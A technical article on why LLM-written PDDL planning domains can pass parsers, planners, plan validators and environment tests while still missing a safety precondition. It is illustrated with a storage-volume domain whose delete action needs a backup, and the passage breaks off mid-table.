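# Planning-domain errors that syntax checkers, plan validators and environment tests cannot detect

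## Planning domains, the loop that refines them, and the errors it can leave

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Its uses include space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017, *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*). The program that does the searching, the planner, is general-purpose. It has no built-in knowledge of telescopes or traffic lights, so it relies on a formal description, called the *planning domain*, of when each action is possible and what it changes. The planner treats every line of this description as true, so mistakes in the domain carry over into the plans.

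Writing planning domains by hand is tedious and error-prone, even for experts, so researchers now have large language models write them from ordinary prose. Software checks the result and the model corrects it. This works well, but the mistakes that remain are hard to catch. A domain can pass every check and still lack a rule that protects someone's data, so a person has to decide whether the domain is finished.

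### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a set of facts. Whatever the set contains is true at that moment, and whatever it leaves out is false. An action has *preconditions*, which are the conditions that must hold before anyone may apply it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, give the standard rule. An action *a* applies in a state *s* if *s* contains all the facts that *a* requires to be true and none of the facts that *a* requires to be false. Applying it produces the next state:

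s′ = (s \ deletes(a)) ∪ adds(a)

The new state is the old state with the facts the action deletes removed and the facts it adds then put in. A fact the action neither deletes nor adds keeps its old value, so a forgotten effect triggers no error message. The planner continues from a state that no longer matches the world.

A *planning problem* adds a set of objects, an initial state and a goal. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action applies in the state that the previous one produced, and the last state satisfies the goal. This definition refers only to the domain and the problem, not to the world outside them. Because a plan's validity is relative to a domain, the same sequence can be valid under one domain and invalid under another.

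Most domains are written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* describes the language's core as a standard syntax for the older STRIPS way of writing actions, with their conditions and consequences. PDDL separates the domain from the problem, so one domain can serve any number of problems. A wrong precondition in the domain is therefore present in all of them, including problems that nobody thought of during testing. Actions in PDDL are templates with variables, such as "delete ?v" for any volume ?v, and the planner fills in the objects of each problem.

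### A domain for storage volumes

One example is an agent that manages storage volumes, the virtual disks where other programs keep their data. Three facts describe each volume: whether it is present, whether it is detached from the machine that was using it, and whether it is backed up. The agent has four actions.

```
(define (domain storage-volumes)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
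  (:types volume)
  (:predicates (present ?v - volume)
               (detached ?v - volume)
               (backed-up ?v - volume))

  (:action snapshot
    :parameters (?v - volume)
    :precondition (present ?v)
    :effect (backed-up ?v))

  (:action detach
    :parameters (?v - volume)
    :precondition (present ?v)
    :effect (detached ?v))

  (:action write
    :parameters (?v - volume)
    :precondition (and (present ?v) (not (detached ?v)))
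    :effect (not (backed-up ?v)))

  (:action delete
    :parameters (?v - volume)
    :precondition (and (present ?v) (detached ?v) (backed-up ?v))
    :effect (not (present ?v))))
```

Writing to a volume deletes the fact `backed-up` because the write makes the existing backup stale. No action reattaches a volume, which keeps the example small.

Suppose a problem has one volume, an initial state containing only the fact present, and the goal that the volume be gone. One plan is snapshot, detach, delete. The first two steps change the state from {present} to {present, backed-up} and then to {present, backed-up, detached}. All three preconditions of delete now hold, and delete removes present. Detaching before taking the snapshot also works. The sequence snapshot, write, detach, delete fails at the fourth step because write removes backed-up and nothing restores it, so delete cannot be applied.

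Sequences like these make good tests, either as *positive plans*, which the domain must accept, or as *negative plans*, which it must reject. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) attach a step number to every negative plan. All the actions before that step must be applicable, and the action at that step must not be. The step number for the sequence with the stale backup is four.

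The storage system, which is the environment the agent acts in, refuses to delete a volume that is attached or absent, but it will delete one that has no backup. It therefore enforces two of the three preconditions of delete. The third, that the volume is backed up, exists only in the domain. It is a *safety precondition*, a condition that is there to prevent harm, whether or not the environment would refuse the action without it. Three facts give eight possible states for a volume. The domain above permits deletion in one of them and the storage system permits it in two, so they differ only when the volume is present, detached and not backed up. Deleting the volume in that state destroys the only copy of the data.

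PDDL has no special notation for this difference. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long take to mean that a domain should describe how the world behaves and leave out hints about how to search for a plan. The backup rule says what the agent ought to do, which is neither physics nor a search hint, yet it is listed with the physical preconditions and written in the same form.

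The domain printed above is the *intended domain*, the one the author should have written, including the rules that the environment does not enforce. In practice, the intended domain seldom exists as a file. In *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, Vallati and McCluskey (2021) distinguish an application's requirements, the interpretation that a person or an automated technique forms of them, and the model that is written down. The backup rule can be lost at either step. It may never have entered the interpretation, perhaps because the operators considered it too obvious to mention, or it may have been understood but left out of the PDDL. In experiments, researchers use a *reference domain*, a trusted and usually hand-written domain that stands in for the intended one. People who have a domain generated for real use normally lack a reference domain, because if they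 had one they would use it instead.

### The refinement loop

A language model rarely gets a domain right at the first attempt, so current systems put it in a *refinement loop*. The model reads a description and writes a domain, often together with a problem. A parser looks for syntax errors, a planner tries to solve the problem, and a validator steps through the resulting plan or through plans that someone supplied. Some systems also run plans in an environment or have a second language model criticise them. The first model receives each fault as a message and edits the domain, and the checks run again. An *atomic repair* is the smallest possible edit, which adds or removes a single precondition or effect. The loop ends when the checks find no more faults or the budget runs out. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a loop that halts at the first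 round in which the validator accepts the current plan, for the current problem, under the current domain. The loop produces all three, so the model has partly written the standard it is checked against.

### Permissive and restrictive errors

A *permissive error* makes a domain accept an action or plan that the intended domain forbids, while a *restrictive error* makes it reject one that the intended domain allows.

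Removing backed-up from the preconditions of delete creates a permissive error. The domain then accepts detach followed by delete as a plan for getting rid of the volume. This plan is one step shorter than any correct plan, so a planner that looks for short plans will choose it, and the storage system will carry it out without reporting an error.

A restrictive error would be an extra precondition, `detached`, on the `snapshot` action. A model might add it if its training text contained a lot of advice to take disks offline before copying them. The domain would then reject the plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` at the first step. Deletion would remain possible because the agent could detach the volume first. But a user who wants a volume backed up and still attached would find that no plan exists, which is at least a reason to inspect the domain file, whereas the missing backup rule gives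 no such reason.

Effects can be wrong in both directions too.

| Fault in the written domain | Kind of error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| delete lacks the precondition backed-up | permissive | accepts detach, delete |
| write lacks its delete effect on backed-up | permissive | accepts snapshot, write, detach, delete |
| snapshot has the extra precondition detached | restrictive | rejects snapshot, detach, delete |
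| snapshot lacks its add effect backed-up | restrictive | rejects every deletion of a volume that starts without a backup |

A single domain may contain errors of both kinds, in which case it is neither stricter nor looser than the intended one overall.

Research on learning domains from recorded behaviour has studied the same two directions under other names. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, treat a domain as the set of transitions it allows, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If that set lies inside the true one, the domain is *sound*. Its plans will work, but it will often exclude valid plans. If the set contains the true one, the domain is *complete*. It will have a plan whenever a real one exists, but its plans may fail. In the storage example, dropping the backup rule adds one transition per volume, and the extra precondition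 on snapshot removes two.

Learning methods designed for safety tolerate restrictive errors. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, call a learned domain *safe* if every action it allows is also possible in the real domain and leads to the same state. They show a learned domain in which a truck may move only if the package is at some known location, although driving the truck does not depend on the package. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, use the same definition of safety, and call a domain too permissive if it allows plans that cannot be carried out or do not reach the goal.

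In that definition, the "real" domain is the one that generates the observed behaviour. Measured against the storage system, the domain without the backup rule is therefore safe in this technical sense, because the system performs every deletion the domain allows, with exactly the predicted result. Mordoch and colleagues say their guarantee serves partly as a foundation on which a planner can enforce more conventional notions of safety, but someone still has to supply those notions. Agreement with the environment is therefore not enough, and permissive and restrictive errors have to be judged against the intended domain.

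### Four levels of development

Whichever way a domain errs, it can also be classified by how far it has been developed. Bercher and colleagues use a four-level scale, which they credit to McCluskey and Porteous's *Engineering and compiling planning domain models to promote validity and efficiency* (1997). An *initial* domain covers some aspects of the application but still has syntax errors. A *compilable* domain has correct syntax, so planners and syntax checkers can read it, but it does not capture the full dynamics. A *runnable* domain lets a suitable planner solve at least some of the application's problems. A *proven* domain satisfies the application's requirements and is fit for production, though "proven" here means tried and found good rather than formally proved.

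A parser can establish that a domain is compilable, the second level, and a planner can establish that it is runnable, the third, by finding a plan. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) describes the domains that language models produce as "often syntactically correct but semantically flawed", meaning compilable but little more. A domain is runnable if some problems in it can be solved, so the storage domain is runnable with or without its backup rule.

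Measurements show the gap between the third level and the fourth. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a refinement loop wrote domains and problems for 106 planning tasks, and the resulting plans were then executed in environments the loop had no access to. With the best model tested, 104 of the 106 runs produced something a planner could solve, but nine of the resulting plans failed in the environment. Without the component that uses a language model to criticise the plan, the number of plans that failed rose to 28. Some of these failures may not be domain errors, because the loop also wrote the problem files, and the step that translates plans into the environment's format fails on about 2 percent of correct plans. Still, the planner had found a plan in every case. The environments were also stricter than the storage system would be, since they enforced every precondition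 of a trusted domain.

The fourth level's requirement is easier to state than to test. McCluskey and colleagues call a domain complete for a problem if every plan it yields is acceptable under the requirements and every acceptable solution is among its plans. A permissive error can violate the first condition, and a restrictive error can violate the second. (Aineto and Scala's definition of completeness is weaker and includes only the second condition.) McCluskey and colleagues also require accuracy, meaning that every assertion in the domain is true of the application. A domain can be complete without being accurate, they point out, if its false part never affects the problems that the application has to solve. They report that people usually validate a domain by running a planner and seeing whether it produces an acceptable plan.

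Suppose a reviewer receives a generated storage domain with a clean report. The parser found no errors, the planner solved every test problem, the validator accepted every plan, and each plan ran to the end on the storage system. Both the intended domain and one that lets a plan delete volumes without a backup could produce this report. The reviewer still has to work out what the passed checks show about the domain they received.

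## What each automatic check compares the domain with

An automatic check looks for mismatches between the domain and something else. A parser compares the domain with a grammar, a planner compares it with a problem file, and a test run compares it with the storage system. If a rule appears in none of these, the checks cannot detect that the domain omits it.

This section applies the checks to the two permissive errors from the storage example. In one faulty version of the domain file, `delete` lacks the precondition `backed-up`, and in the other, `write` lacks the effect that removes `backed-up`. The test problem is the earlier one, in which an attached volume without a backup must be deleted.

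### Parser and type checker

A parser compares the text of the domain with PDDL's grammar. A type checker compares each use of a name with its declaration. For example, it checks that `backed-up` has one argument, that the argument is a volume, and that the variable is one of the action's parameters. Passing these checks proves that a planner can read the file. Both faulty versions pass because the grammar allows a list of two preconditions as well as a list of three.

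Correct syntax guarantees very little about meaning. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) forced a 32-billion-parameter model to produce only text that fits the PDDL grammar. This eliminated syntax errors, but 98 percent of the files the model wrote for Blocksworld, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks, had semantic errors.

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early refinement loop in which software checked the syntax of planning domains and people checked their meaning. GPT-4 wrote 41 actions across three domains: a household robot, parcel logistics and changing a tyre. It wrote one action at a time and added each new predicate to a list that later actions could reuse. Short scripts caught errors such as a predicate with the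 same name as a type. VAL, a widely used PDDL toolkit with a parser and a plan validator, caught wrong argument types. GPT-4 received each error as an English sentence and corrected the action in the same conversation.

Graduate students who knew PDDL then went through the domains and marked 59 errors, not counting the slips that the scripts had caught. Three were syntax errors and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. In one case, the action for picking up an object allowed it to be picked up with something stacked on top, although the model had a predicate for stacked objects available. This is a permissive error, like the missing backup rule. Once someone had described the factual errors, GPT-4 corrected all 56, using 59 messages. Even in 2023, then, GPT-4 could repair the errors easily, but a person had to find them first, and Guan and colleagues warn that this person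 may certify a wrong domain by mistake.

### Static consistency and reachability

Static checks compare parts of the domain with one another and with the problem file, without searching for a plan. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, built a loop that checked for 15 kinds of inconsistency. GPT-4 wrote the domain and the problem together in JSON, which a program later converted to PDDL. The loop returned each inconsistency to the model with a description and one or more suggested fixes, for up to 15 rounds.

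Most of the errors the checks found were bookkeeping mistakes, with wrong argument types making up 37 percent and undeclared parameters another 26 percent. Only two of the 15 checks relate to what the actions do. One detects goal facts that no action produces, which is a restrictive error, and it accounted for 0.16 percent of the total. The other detects initial facts that no precondition mentions. It accounted for about 1.5 percent and could in principle expose the missing backup rule. Without that rule, no action in the storage domain requires `backed-up`, so the check would flag a problem in which some volume starts out with a backup.

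The test problem has no such volume, so it doesn't trigger the message. When the message appears, the first fix it lists is to remove the fact from the initial state, which stops the warning but leaves the domain unchanged. The message would never appear if the domain also had an action that required `backed-up`, such as one that restores a volume from its backup.

Reachability analysis starts from the initial state and collects every fact that could become true and every action that could become applicable. The planner Fast Downward does this while translating PDDL into its internal form. To reduce computation, it ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once it has been reached. Removing a precondition can only enlarge the set of reachable actions, so the analysis reports nothing when `delete` is missing one. Its output is also the same whether or not `write` has its delete effect.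 It does reveal a missing add effect in `snapshot`, because `delete` then becomes unreachable.

Current loops still use the analysis only to find domains that allow too little. The loop of Laule and colleagues passes on Fast Downward's counts of reachable facts and actions only when the planner has found the problem unsolvable. *LAPI(S)2*, by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, checks for unsatisfiable preconditions, unreachable actions and unsupported goals.

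Smirnov and colleagues have one test that can flag a domain that allows too much. After planning, they list the actions that the plan left out, and they count the domain as valid for the problem if the plan used every action. Without the backup rule, the shortest plan is `detach`, `delete`, so the list would contain `snapshot` and `write`. Seeing `snapshot` there could lead a reader to the missing rule. But the intended domain also fails this test, because its shortest plans never write to the volume. A model could fix that only by inventing a rule that makes writing necessary. In the experiments, the share of actions that appeared in a plan ranged from 33 percent in the tyre domain to 100 percent in the simplest one. Smirnov and colleagues produced the list at the end of the pipeline and did not use it to make further revisions. They do not claim that their checks guarantee a correct domain.

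### The planner

If the planner finds a plan, the problem is solvable in the domain as written, but this doesn't show that it should be solvable that way. Errors that make the domain too permissive only make a plan easier to find. If the backup rule is missing, the planner returns `detach`, `delete`. With the faulty `write` action, it may well return `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, which is a correct plan even though the domain contains an error.

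*Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a planner's failure reveals an omission. The researchers took correct domains from 15 environments, removed randomly chosen terms from the preconditions and effects, and ran a planner on the original problems. With one term missing, the planner failed to find a plan in 14 percent of cases on average. It still found one in the other 86 percent, leaving the omission undetected. With three terms missing, it failed in about 30 percent. Removing a precondition never invalidates a plan, so these failures must come from missing effects, apart from any searches that ran out of resources.

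In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define *executability* as the share of problems that a planner can solve. They generated domains for 30 drone tasks, such as delivery, inspection and watering plants, with nine problems per task. Their best method reached 95 percent executability. They add that a solved problem shows only that the generated rules allow a plan from the start to the goal, and that a robot might be unable to carry out that plan.

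### The plan validator

VAL's plan validator takes a domain, a problem and a plan. It applies the usual definition of a valid plan step by step, using the preconditions in the domain file it receives (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004).

When VAL checks the plan `detach`, `delete` against the domain without the backup rule, `detach` applies because the volume is present, and it adds `detached`. The volume is now present and detached, which is all that this version of `delete` requires. `delete` then removes `present`, the goal holds, and VAL reports a valid plan. With the intended domain, the same plan fails at step two, and VAL's repair advice is to make `backed-up` true before that step. VAL derives its advice from preconditions, invariants and goals that do not hold, so it produces no advice about a precondition that is missing from the file.

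The original use of VAL explains this design. The organisers of the 2002 International Planning Competition used it to check several thousand plans from competing planners against fixed domains. A refinement loop uses VAL to test the domain itself, but VAL still checks each plan against that domain. It will therefore accept every plan from a planner that works properly, even if the domain is wrong. According to a Linköping University course page, validation is mainly useful to people writing their own planner.

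How much a validated plan shows depends on which domain VAL checked it against. In the experiments of Kagitha and colleagues, VAL checked plans against the reference domain and problem, and a failed plan was evidence of a faulty translation. A loop in real use has no reference domain, so VAL checks plans against the generated one.

VAL is more informative when the plan comes from a source other than the planner. Suppose the storage operators supply the positive plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`. If the domain's `snapshot` action wrongly requires `detached`, VAL rejects the plan at step one, which gives the loop a specific action to check. When the planner finds no plan, Guan and colleagues suggest asking the user for one that ought to work and finding the first step whose preconditions fail. In their household domain, such a plan would expose a slicing action that required the food to be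 on a cutting board and on a piece of furniture at the same time.

They have no such procedure for permissive errors. Nobody looks for a missing precondition until a user rejects a plan or the plan fails in the real environment. Both faulty storage domains accept the plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, as the intended domain does, but a negative plan would distinguish them.

### Execution in an environment

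Running a plan in a simulator compares the domain with something the language model did not write. Musumeci and colleagues generated plans for 20 problems in each of seven benchmark domains. All the plans passed VAL, but only 73 percent ran successfully in a simulator that followed the reference domain. In the Storage benchmark, the figure was 35 percent. Some of the failures may have occurred because a language model mistranslated the generated names into the simulator's names. The 73 percent was measured after the system had already used the simulator's feedback to improve its files.

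These simulators are stricter than the storage system, which completes both the sequence `detach`, `delete` and the sequence `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` without an error. A successful run proves that the environment permits one sequence of actions from one starting state.

Mahdavi and colleagues wanted more from the environment than a verdict on finished plans. When a planner finds no plan, it gives no clue about which action is at fault, so they replaced planning with random exploration. An *exploration walk* of length T is a sequence of T actions, each drawn at random from the actions that are legal at that point. For two systems A and B, the one-way measure is

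m(A→B) = the share of walks drawn in A that B can also execute, averaged over all problems and all lengths from 1 to a maximum (10 in the reported scores)

With E for the environment and D for the generated domain, the full score is the harmonic mean of the two directions:

score = 2 / (1/m(E→D) + 1/m(D→E))

Walks drawn in the environment reveal restrictive errors, because the domain rejects an action that the environment has just executed. Permissive errors show up in walks drawn in the domain, provided that the environment rejects the action. A domain with no preconditions can execute every walk from the environment, so its m(E→D) is 1. If only 2 percent of its own walks run in the environment, an ordinary average of the two scores is still 0.51, but the harmonic mean is 0.04.

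In the loop used by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote several candidate domains per round, the one with the best walk score was selected, and GPT-4 received one failed walk and a description of the state in which it failed. After at most four rounds per attempt, the best variant solved 66 percent of the tasks in ten benchmark environments, compared with 29 percent when GPT-4 planned without PDDL. The walk score sometimes failed to predict whether a domain would solve the tasks. A generated domain for the Movie environment solved all ten tasks with a walk score of 0.07, while one for Hiking scored 1.00 and solved none. Mahdavi and colleagues note that even a perfect solve rate does not show that a domain is equivalent to the reference.

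Walks compare in both directions, which improves on running finished plans, but in the storage example they give the wrong domain the higher score. Suppose each walk has at most two steps. The storage system permits three first actions, `snapshot`, `detach` and `write`. After `detach` it permits three again, including `delete`. So one two-step walk in nine is `detach` then `delete`, which the intended domain does not permit. Averaged over both lengths, m(E→D) is (1 + 8/9)/2, or about 0.94. The opposite direction is 1, so the intended domain scores 0.97 overall. The domain without the backup rule permits exactly what the storage system permits and scores 1.00. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate would therefore discard the backup rule. If someone ran these walks on live volumes, one two-step walk in nine would also destroy the only copy of the data.

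### Comparison with a reference domain

Only a comparison with the intended rules can show that the backup rule is missing. In experiments, a reference domain supplies those rules. The crudest comparison counts the preconditions and effects in which two domains differ. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) define this count, the action reconstruction error, in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, but argue against relying on it. Adding the effect `present` to `snapshot` counts as one error, the same as removing the backup rule, even though the addition changes nothing because `snapshot` already requires the volume to be present.

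Their alternative compares plans. *Heuristic domain equivalence*, or HDE, takes a sample P of plans from the reference domain and a sample P′ from the generated domain, for the same problem. Oswald and colleagues use this version in their 2026 experiment:

HDE = ½ × (share of P that is valid in the generated domain + share of P′ that is valid in the reference domain)

If the generated domain yields no plans, the second share is zero. The final score is the average over several problems. Restrictive errors lower the first share and permissive errors lower the second. For the storage domain without the backup rule, the first share is always 1. Its five shortest plans for the test problem are the two-step plan `detach`, `delete` and four three-step plans. Only two of the five include a snapshot, so the second share is 0.4 and HDE is 70 percent.

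Huang and colleagues measure the same two directions separately. *Feasibility* is the share of generated plans that run in the reference domain, and *interpretability* is the share of reference plans that run in the generated domain. Interpretability was consistently higher. One would expect this if the generated domains were mostly too permissive, but the language model also wrote the problem files, and errors in those files could also lower feasibility.

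#### An experiment with plan and landmark feedback

The 2026 experiment used eight domains: two classic planning benchmarks, several obscure ones and some new ones that the models could not have seen in training. Three models (gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-chat) wrote each domain from an English description, in 20 trials per domain and method. The loop took its feedback from five problems with at most two reference plans each, and ran for at most 15 refinement steps. The final HDE came from five other problems with up to 100 plans each.

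*Plan feedback* runs the reference plans through VAL in the generated domain. If an action does not apply, or the plan does not reach the goal, the model receives the problem, the plan and VAL's output.

*Landmark feedback* uses a planner to produce plans in the generated domain and checks them against action landmarks computed from the reference domain. An action landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan for a problem. If a plan contains none of a landmark's actions, the method sends a message.

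The simpler method picked one message at random per round, whether it was given one kind of feedback or both. The more elaborate method searched by keeping several versions of the domain, trying different messages on them, and ranking the results partly by H, the number of reference plans that still failed. It stopped as soon as H reached zero.

| Feedback | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-nano | deepseek-chat |
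|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54% (17) | 46% (30) | 44% (13) |
| plans, random message | 64% (31) | 58% (44) | 47% (15) |
| plans, search | 68% (28) | 65% (46) | 46% (17) |
| landmarks, random message | 71% (35) | 61% (42) | 48% (22) |
| landmarks, search | 72% (27) | 61% (42) | 51% (20) |
| both, random message | 67% (32) | 61% (37) | 45% (11) |
| both, search | 71% (34) | 66% (43) | 48% (18) |

The percentages are average HDE, and the numbers in brackets count the domains, out of 160, that reached 100 percent. Feedback clearly helped the two gpt-5 models, but it helped deepseek-chat little, if at all, given standard errors of around five points. No kind of feedback was best in every case. With both kinds of feedback and search, gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect domain for each of the eight tasks, though it did so in only one of 20 trials for pacman-63. The best combination in the table,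 gpt-5-nano with plan feedback and search, still left 114 of 160 domains detectably different from the reference.

Plan feedback cannot detect a missing precondition, however many rounds it runs, because it uses only plans that the domain should accept, and a missing precondition never makes such a plan fail. Given the storage domain without the backup rule, it would produce no message, and the search would find H = 0 in the first version and stop. The search with landmark feedback has the same problem because H counts only failed reference plans. It can stop while the generated domain still violates landmarks, but the random method with landmarks continues until no violation remains or the budget runs out. For gpt-5-mini, the random method with landmarks produced more perfect domains than the search, 35 against 27, but the other two models show almost no difference.

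One result looks very much like this blind spot. On a new domain called checkers, gpt-5-nano with both kinds of feedback and search averaged exactly 50 percent on HDE, with a standard error of zero and no perfect domain in 20 trials. A domain scores 50 percent if it accepts all the reference plans but none of its own plans work in the reference domain. The opposite pattern would give the same score, and the published figures do not separate the two halves. But a search that stops once the reference plans pass would tend to produce the first pattern, in which the domain is too permissive.

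Landmarks can catch an error that plan feedback misses. In the storage problem the volume starts without a backup, so every correct plan contains `snapshot`, which makes `snapshot` a landmark. The plan `detach`, `delete` lacks it and triggers a message. The check has to compare each plan separately, because two of the five shortest plans do include `snapshot`. The message names the missing action, but the model has to work out which rule would require it. A model could respond by making `detach` require a backup, which would put `snapshot` into every plan but also forbid detaching a volume without a backup when nobody wants to delete it.

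Landmarks also disregard order, so the plan `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` satisfies them all, and the faulty `write` action goes undetected. They depend on the problem too, so `snapshot` is no longer a landmark if the volume starts out with a backup. Computing landmarks requires a reference domain, but a person could write some by hand. For example, an operator who doesn't know PDDL can still state "No deletion without a snapshot", if they think of it.

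#### What a perfect score leaves open

HDE checks only a finite sample of problems and plans. Oswald and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a single disagreement proves that two domains differ, but agreement on all the sampled plans does not prove that they are equivalent.

HDE can depend on how many plans are sampled, as the faulty `write` action shows. With this fault, the two shortest plans for the test problem have three steps, and both are correct. If the planner returns only these two, HDE is 100 percent. There are also nine four-step plans, one of which writes to the volume after the snapshot. With all eleven plans in the sample, HDE falls to 95 percent. The choice of evaluation problems matters too. If every volume starts with a backup and is never written to, adding more such problems cannot show whether `delete` requires a backup.

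Unlike the walk score, which uses a harmonic mean, HDE uses an ordinary average, so a domain that accepts every action in every state gets at least 50 percent. An average of 71 percent therefore does not mean that 71 percent of the rules are right.

### The checks side by side

The table applies each check to the four faulty storage domains, with the same test problem as before. It leaves out language models as reviewers because they work from the source text. One example is the critic in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), which is prompted to reject a formally valid problem that solves a weaker task. The checks in the last two rows require a reference domain, or at least someone who can state part of it.

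| Check | Compares the domain with | Permissive: `delete` lacks `backed-up` | Permissive: `write` lacks its delete effect | Restrictive: `snapshot` also requires `detached` | Restrictive: `snapshot` lacks its add effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | PDDL grammar and the domain's own declarations | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Static and reachability analysis | its own actions and the initial state | missed, unless some volume starts with a backup | missed | missed | caught |
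| Planner | the goal of the test problem | missed | missed | missed | caught, no plan exists |
| VAL on the planner's plan | the same domain again | missed | missed | missed | no plan to check |
| VAL on the positive plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` | a plan that a person supplied | missed | missed | caught at step 1 | caught at step 3 |
| Running the planner's plan | what the storage system refuses | missed | missed | missed | no plan to run |
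| Exploration walks in both directions | what the storage system permits and refuses | missed, and scored above the intended domain | missed | caught | caught by walks of three or more steps |
| Landmarks | actions that every correct plan contains | caught | missed | missed | no plan to check |
| HDE | sampled plans in both directions | caught | caught if the sample includes the faulty four-step plan | caught | caught |

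## Finding safety preconditions that the tests do not reveal

A test suite can fail to reveal a missing precondition for two reasons. One is a *coverage gap*, where no test reaches a state in which the missing condition is false. For example, if every volume in the test problems always has a backup, even a storage system that enforced the backup rule would never refuse a deletion for lack of one. The other is an *enforcement gap*, where a test reaches such a state but the action succeeds anyway, as when an agent runs `detach` and then `delete` on a volume without a backup and the storage system deletes it.

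More varied tests close a coverage gap, but an enforcement gap remains until someone supplies the refusal.

### Omissions that an environment does expose

Gaps in test coverage are easiest to see in games, which enforce their own rules. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu et al., 2025) presents PDDLego+, a refinement loop for text games in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The language model extends the domain and the problem as the agent explores. If the game rejects an action, the loop resets the game to its state before the plan started and sends the model an error message, with up to five retries per error.

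In one example the researchers describe, the action for putting down an object does not require the agent to be holding it. The planner can then use the action on an object the agent has not picked up, and the game rejects the action. With the model o3-mini, the loop fixed 44 of 47 such execution errors in CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a set of rooms, and 106 of 143 in ALFWorld, a household simulator. Most of the errors came from wrong or missing preconditions and effects. The games' own messages were often as vague as "Nothing happens", so the researchers wrote more specific ones by hand, such as "You can't slice without a knife."

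The researchers also sampled 27 errors that the loop failed to fix in ALFWorld. About a third were wrong preconditions or effects, another third were syntax or typing errors, and the rest were mistakes in the problem file, such as including a wine bottle that the agent had never seen. They add that many wrong preconditions and effects stay "dormant" until a later plan exposes them, and that even successful runs can leave such errors in the domain.

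Only three of ten domains from successful CoinCollector runs were complete. Five left the agent's starting room out of the action for opening a door, and two lacked a condition about closed doors in the action for moving. A domain printed in one of the prompts has a similar omission. Its `open-door` action requires a closed door between two rooms but does not require the agent to be in either of them. Test runs do not expose this mistake if the agent only opens doors in front of it. When the researchers reused the ten domains for new games, the complete ones led to success in 20 of 30 games and the incomplete ones in 28 of 70. These are small numbers, and Gong and colleagues had expected a wider gap.

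Another run shows that finding an error can depend on the agent's route. The model's first domain let the agent move between rooms only through an open door, which worked in the kitchen. The error appeared when the agent reached a backyard with an open passage to the driveway, tried to open a door there and got the reply "No door to open." The model then added a predicate for passages without doors. If the coin had been in the backyard, the run would have ended with the error still in the domain.

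The games enforce all of these omitted rules, so a longer or different game could have revealed them, but no amount of play would have revealed a rule like the one about backups. The checking is still necessary with newer models, because in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7 still wrote problem files that passed every check but did not match the reference.

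### What accepted and refused actions can establish

Aineto and Scala use a *version space* to represent what can be inferred about an action's precondition from watching the action succeed and fail. The version space is the set of all candidate preconditions that fit the observations so far. Each candidate is a set of conditions, each a fact or its negation. If the action succeeded in a state, a candidate fits only if all its conditions hold in that state. If the environment refused the action, at least one of the candidate's conditions must be false in that state.

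The number of candidates doubles with every additional condition, so the method stores only the two ends of the range. At one end is the strictest candidate, S, which contains every condition that the observations still permit. At the other are the loosest candidates, G, of which there may be several. Everything between them also fits. Before any observation, S contains all conditions and their negations, and the only member of G is the empty set, meaning no precondition at all. Two rules then update the ends:

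- After a success in state *s*, remove from S every condition that is false in *s*, so that S becomes S ∩ *s*. Discard any member of G that contains a condition false in *s*.
- After a refusal in state *s*, discard S if all its conditions hold in *s*. Replace each member of G whose conditions all hold in *s* with slightly stricter versions, each of which adds one condition from S that is false in *s*.

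Only refused actions can rule out an empty precondition, because it contains no condition that a successful action could show to be unnecessary. A thousand successful deletions of detached, backed-up volumes are consistent with a `delete` action that requires nothing, and equally consistent with one that requires everything those volumes happened to have in common. Learning methods designed for safety choose the strictest precondition that fits, but the observations themselves do not favour it over the empty one.

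More successes of the same kind soon stop helping, even at the strict end. Aineto and Scala generated 20 problems for each of four competition domains and recorded every step of the solutions. In the original versions of the domains, the number of distinct successful steps stopped growing after the second problem. To obtain refusals, they tried random actions in the states that the plans passed through. In their modified version of Blocksworld, this produced 882 refusals and 66 successes. Refusals were easy to collect because the experiments had a true domain that enforced every precondition.

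### The delete action in numbers

The storage example has three facts, which give six possible conditions and 2⁶ = 64 candidate preconditions for `delete`, some of them self-contradictory. Four observations are enough to narrow these to one.

| Observation | Candidates left | Loosest candidate | Strictest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | nothing | all six conditions |
| success on a present, detached, backed-up volume | 8 | nothing | `present`, `detached`, `backed-up` |
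| refusal on an attached volume that is present and backed up | 4 | `detached` | `present`, `detached`, `backed-up` |
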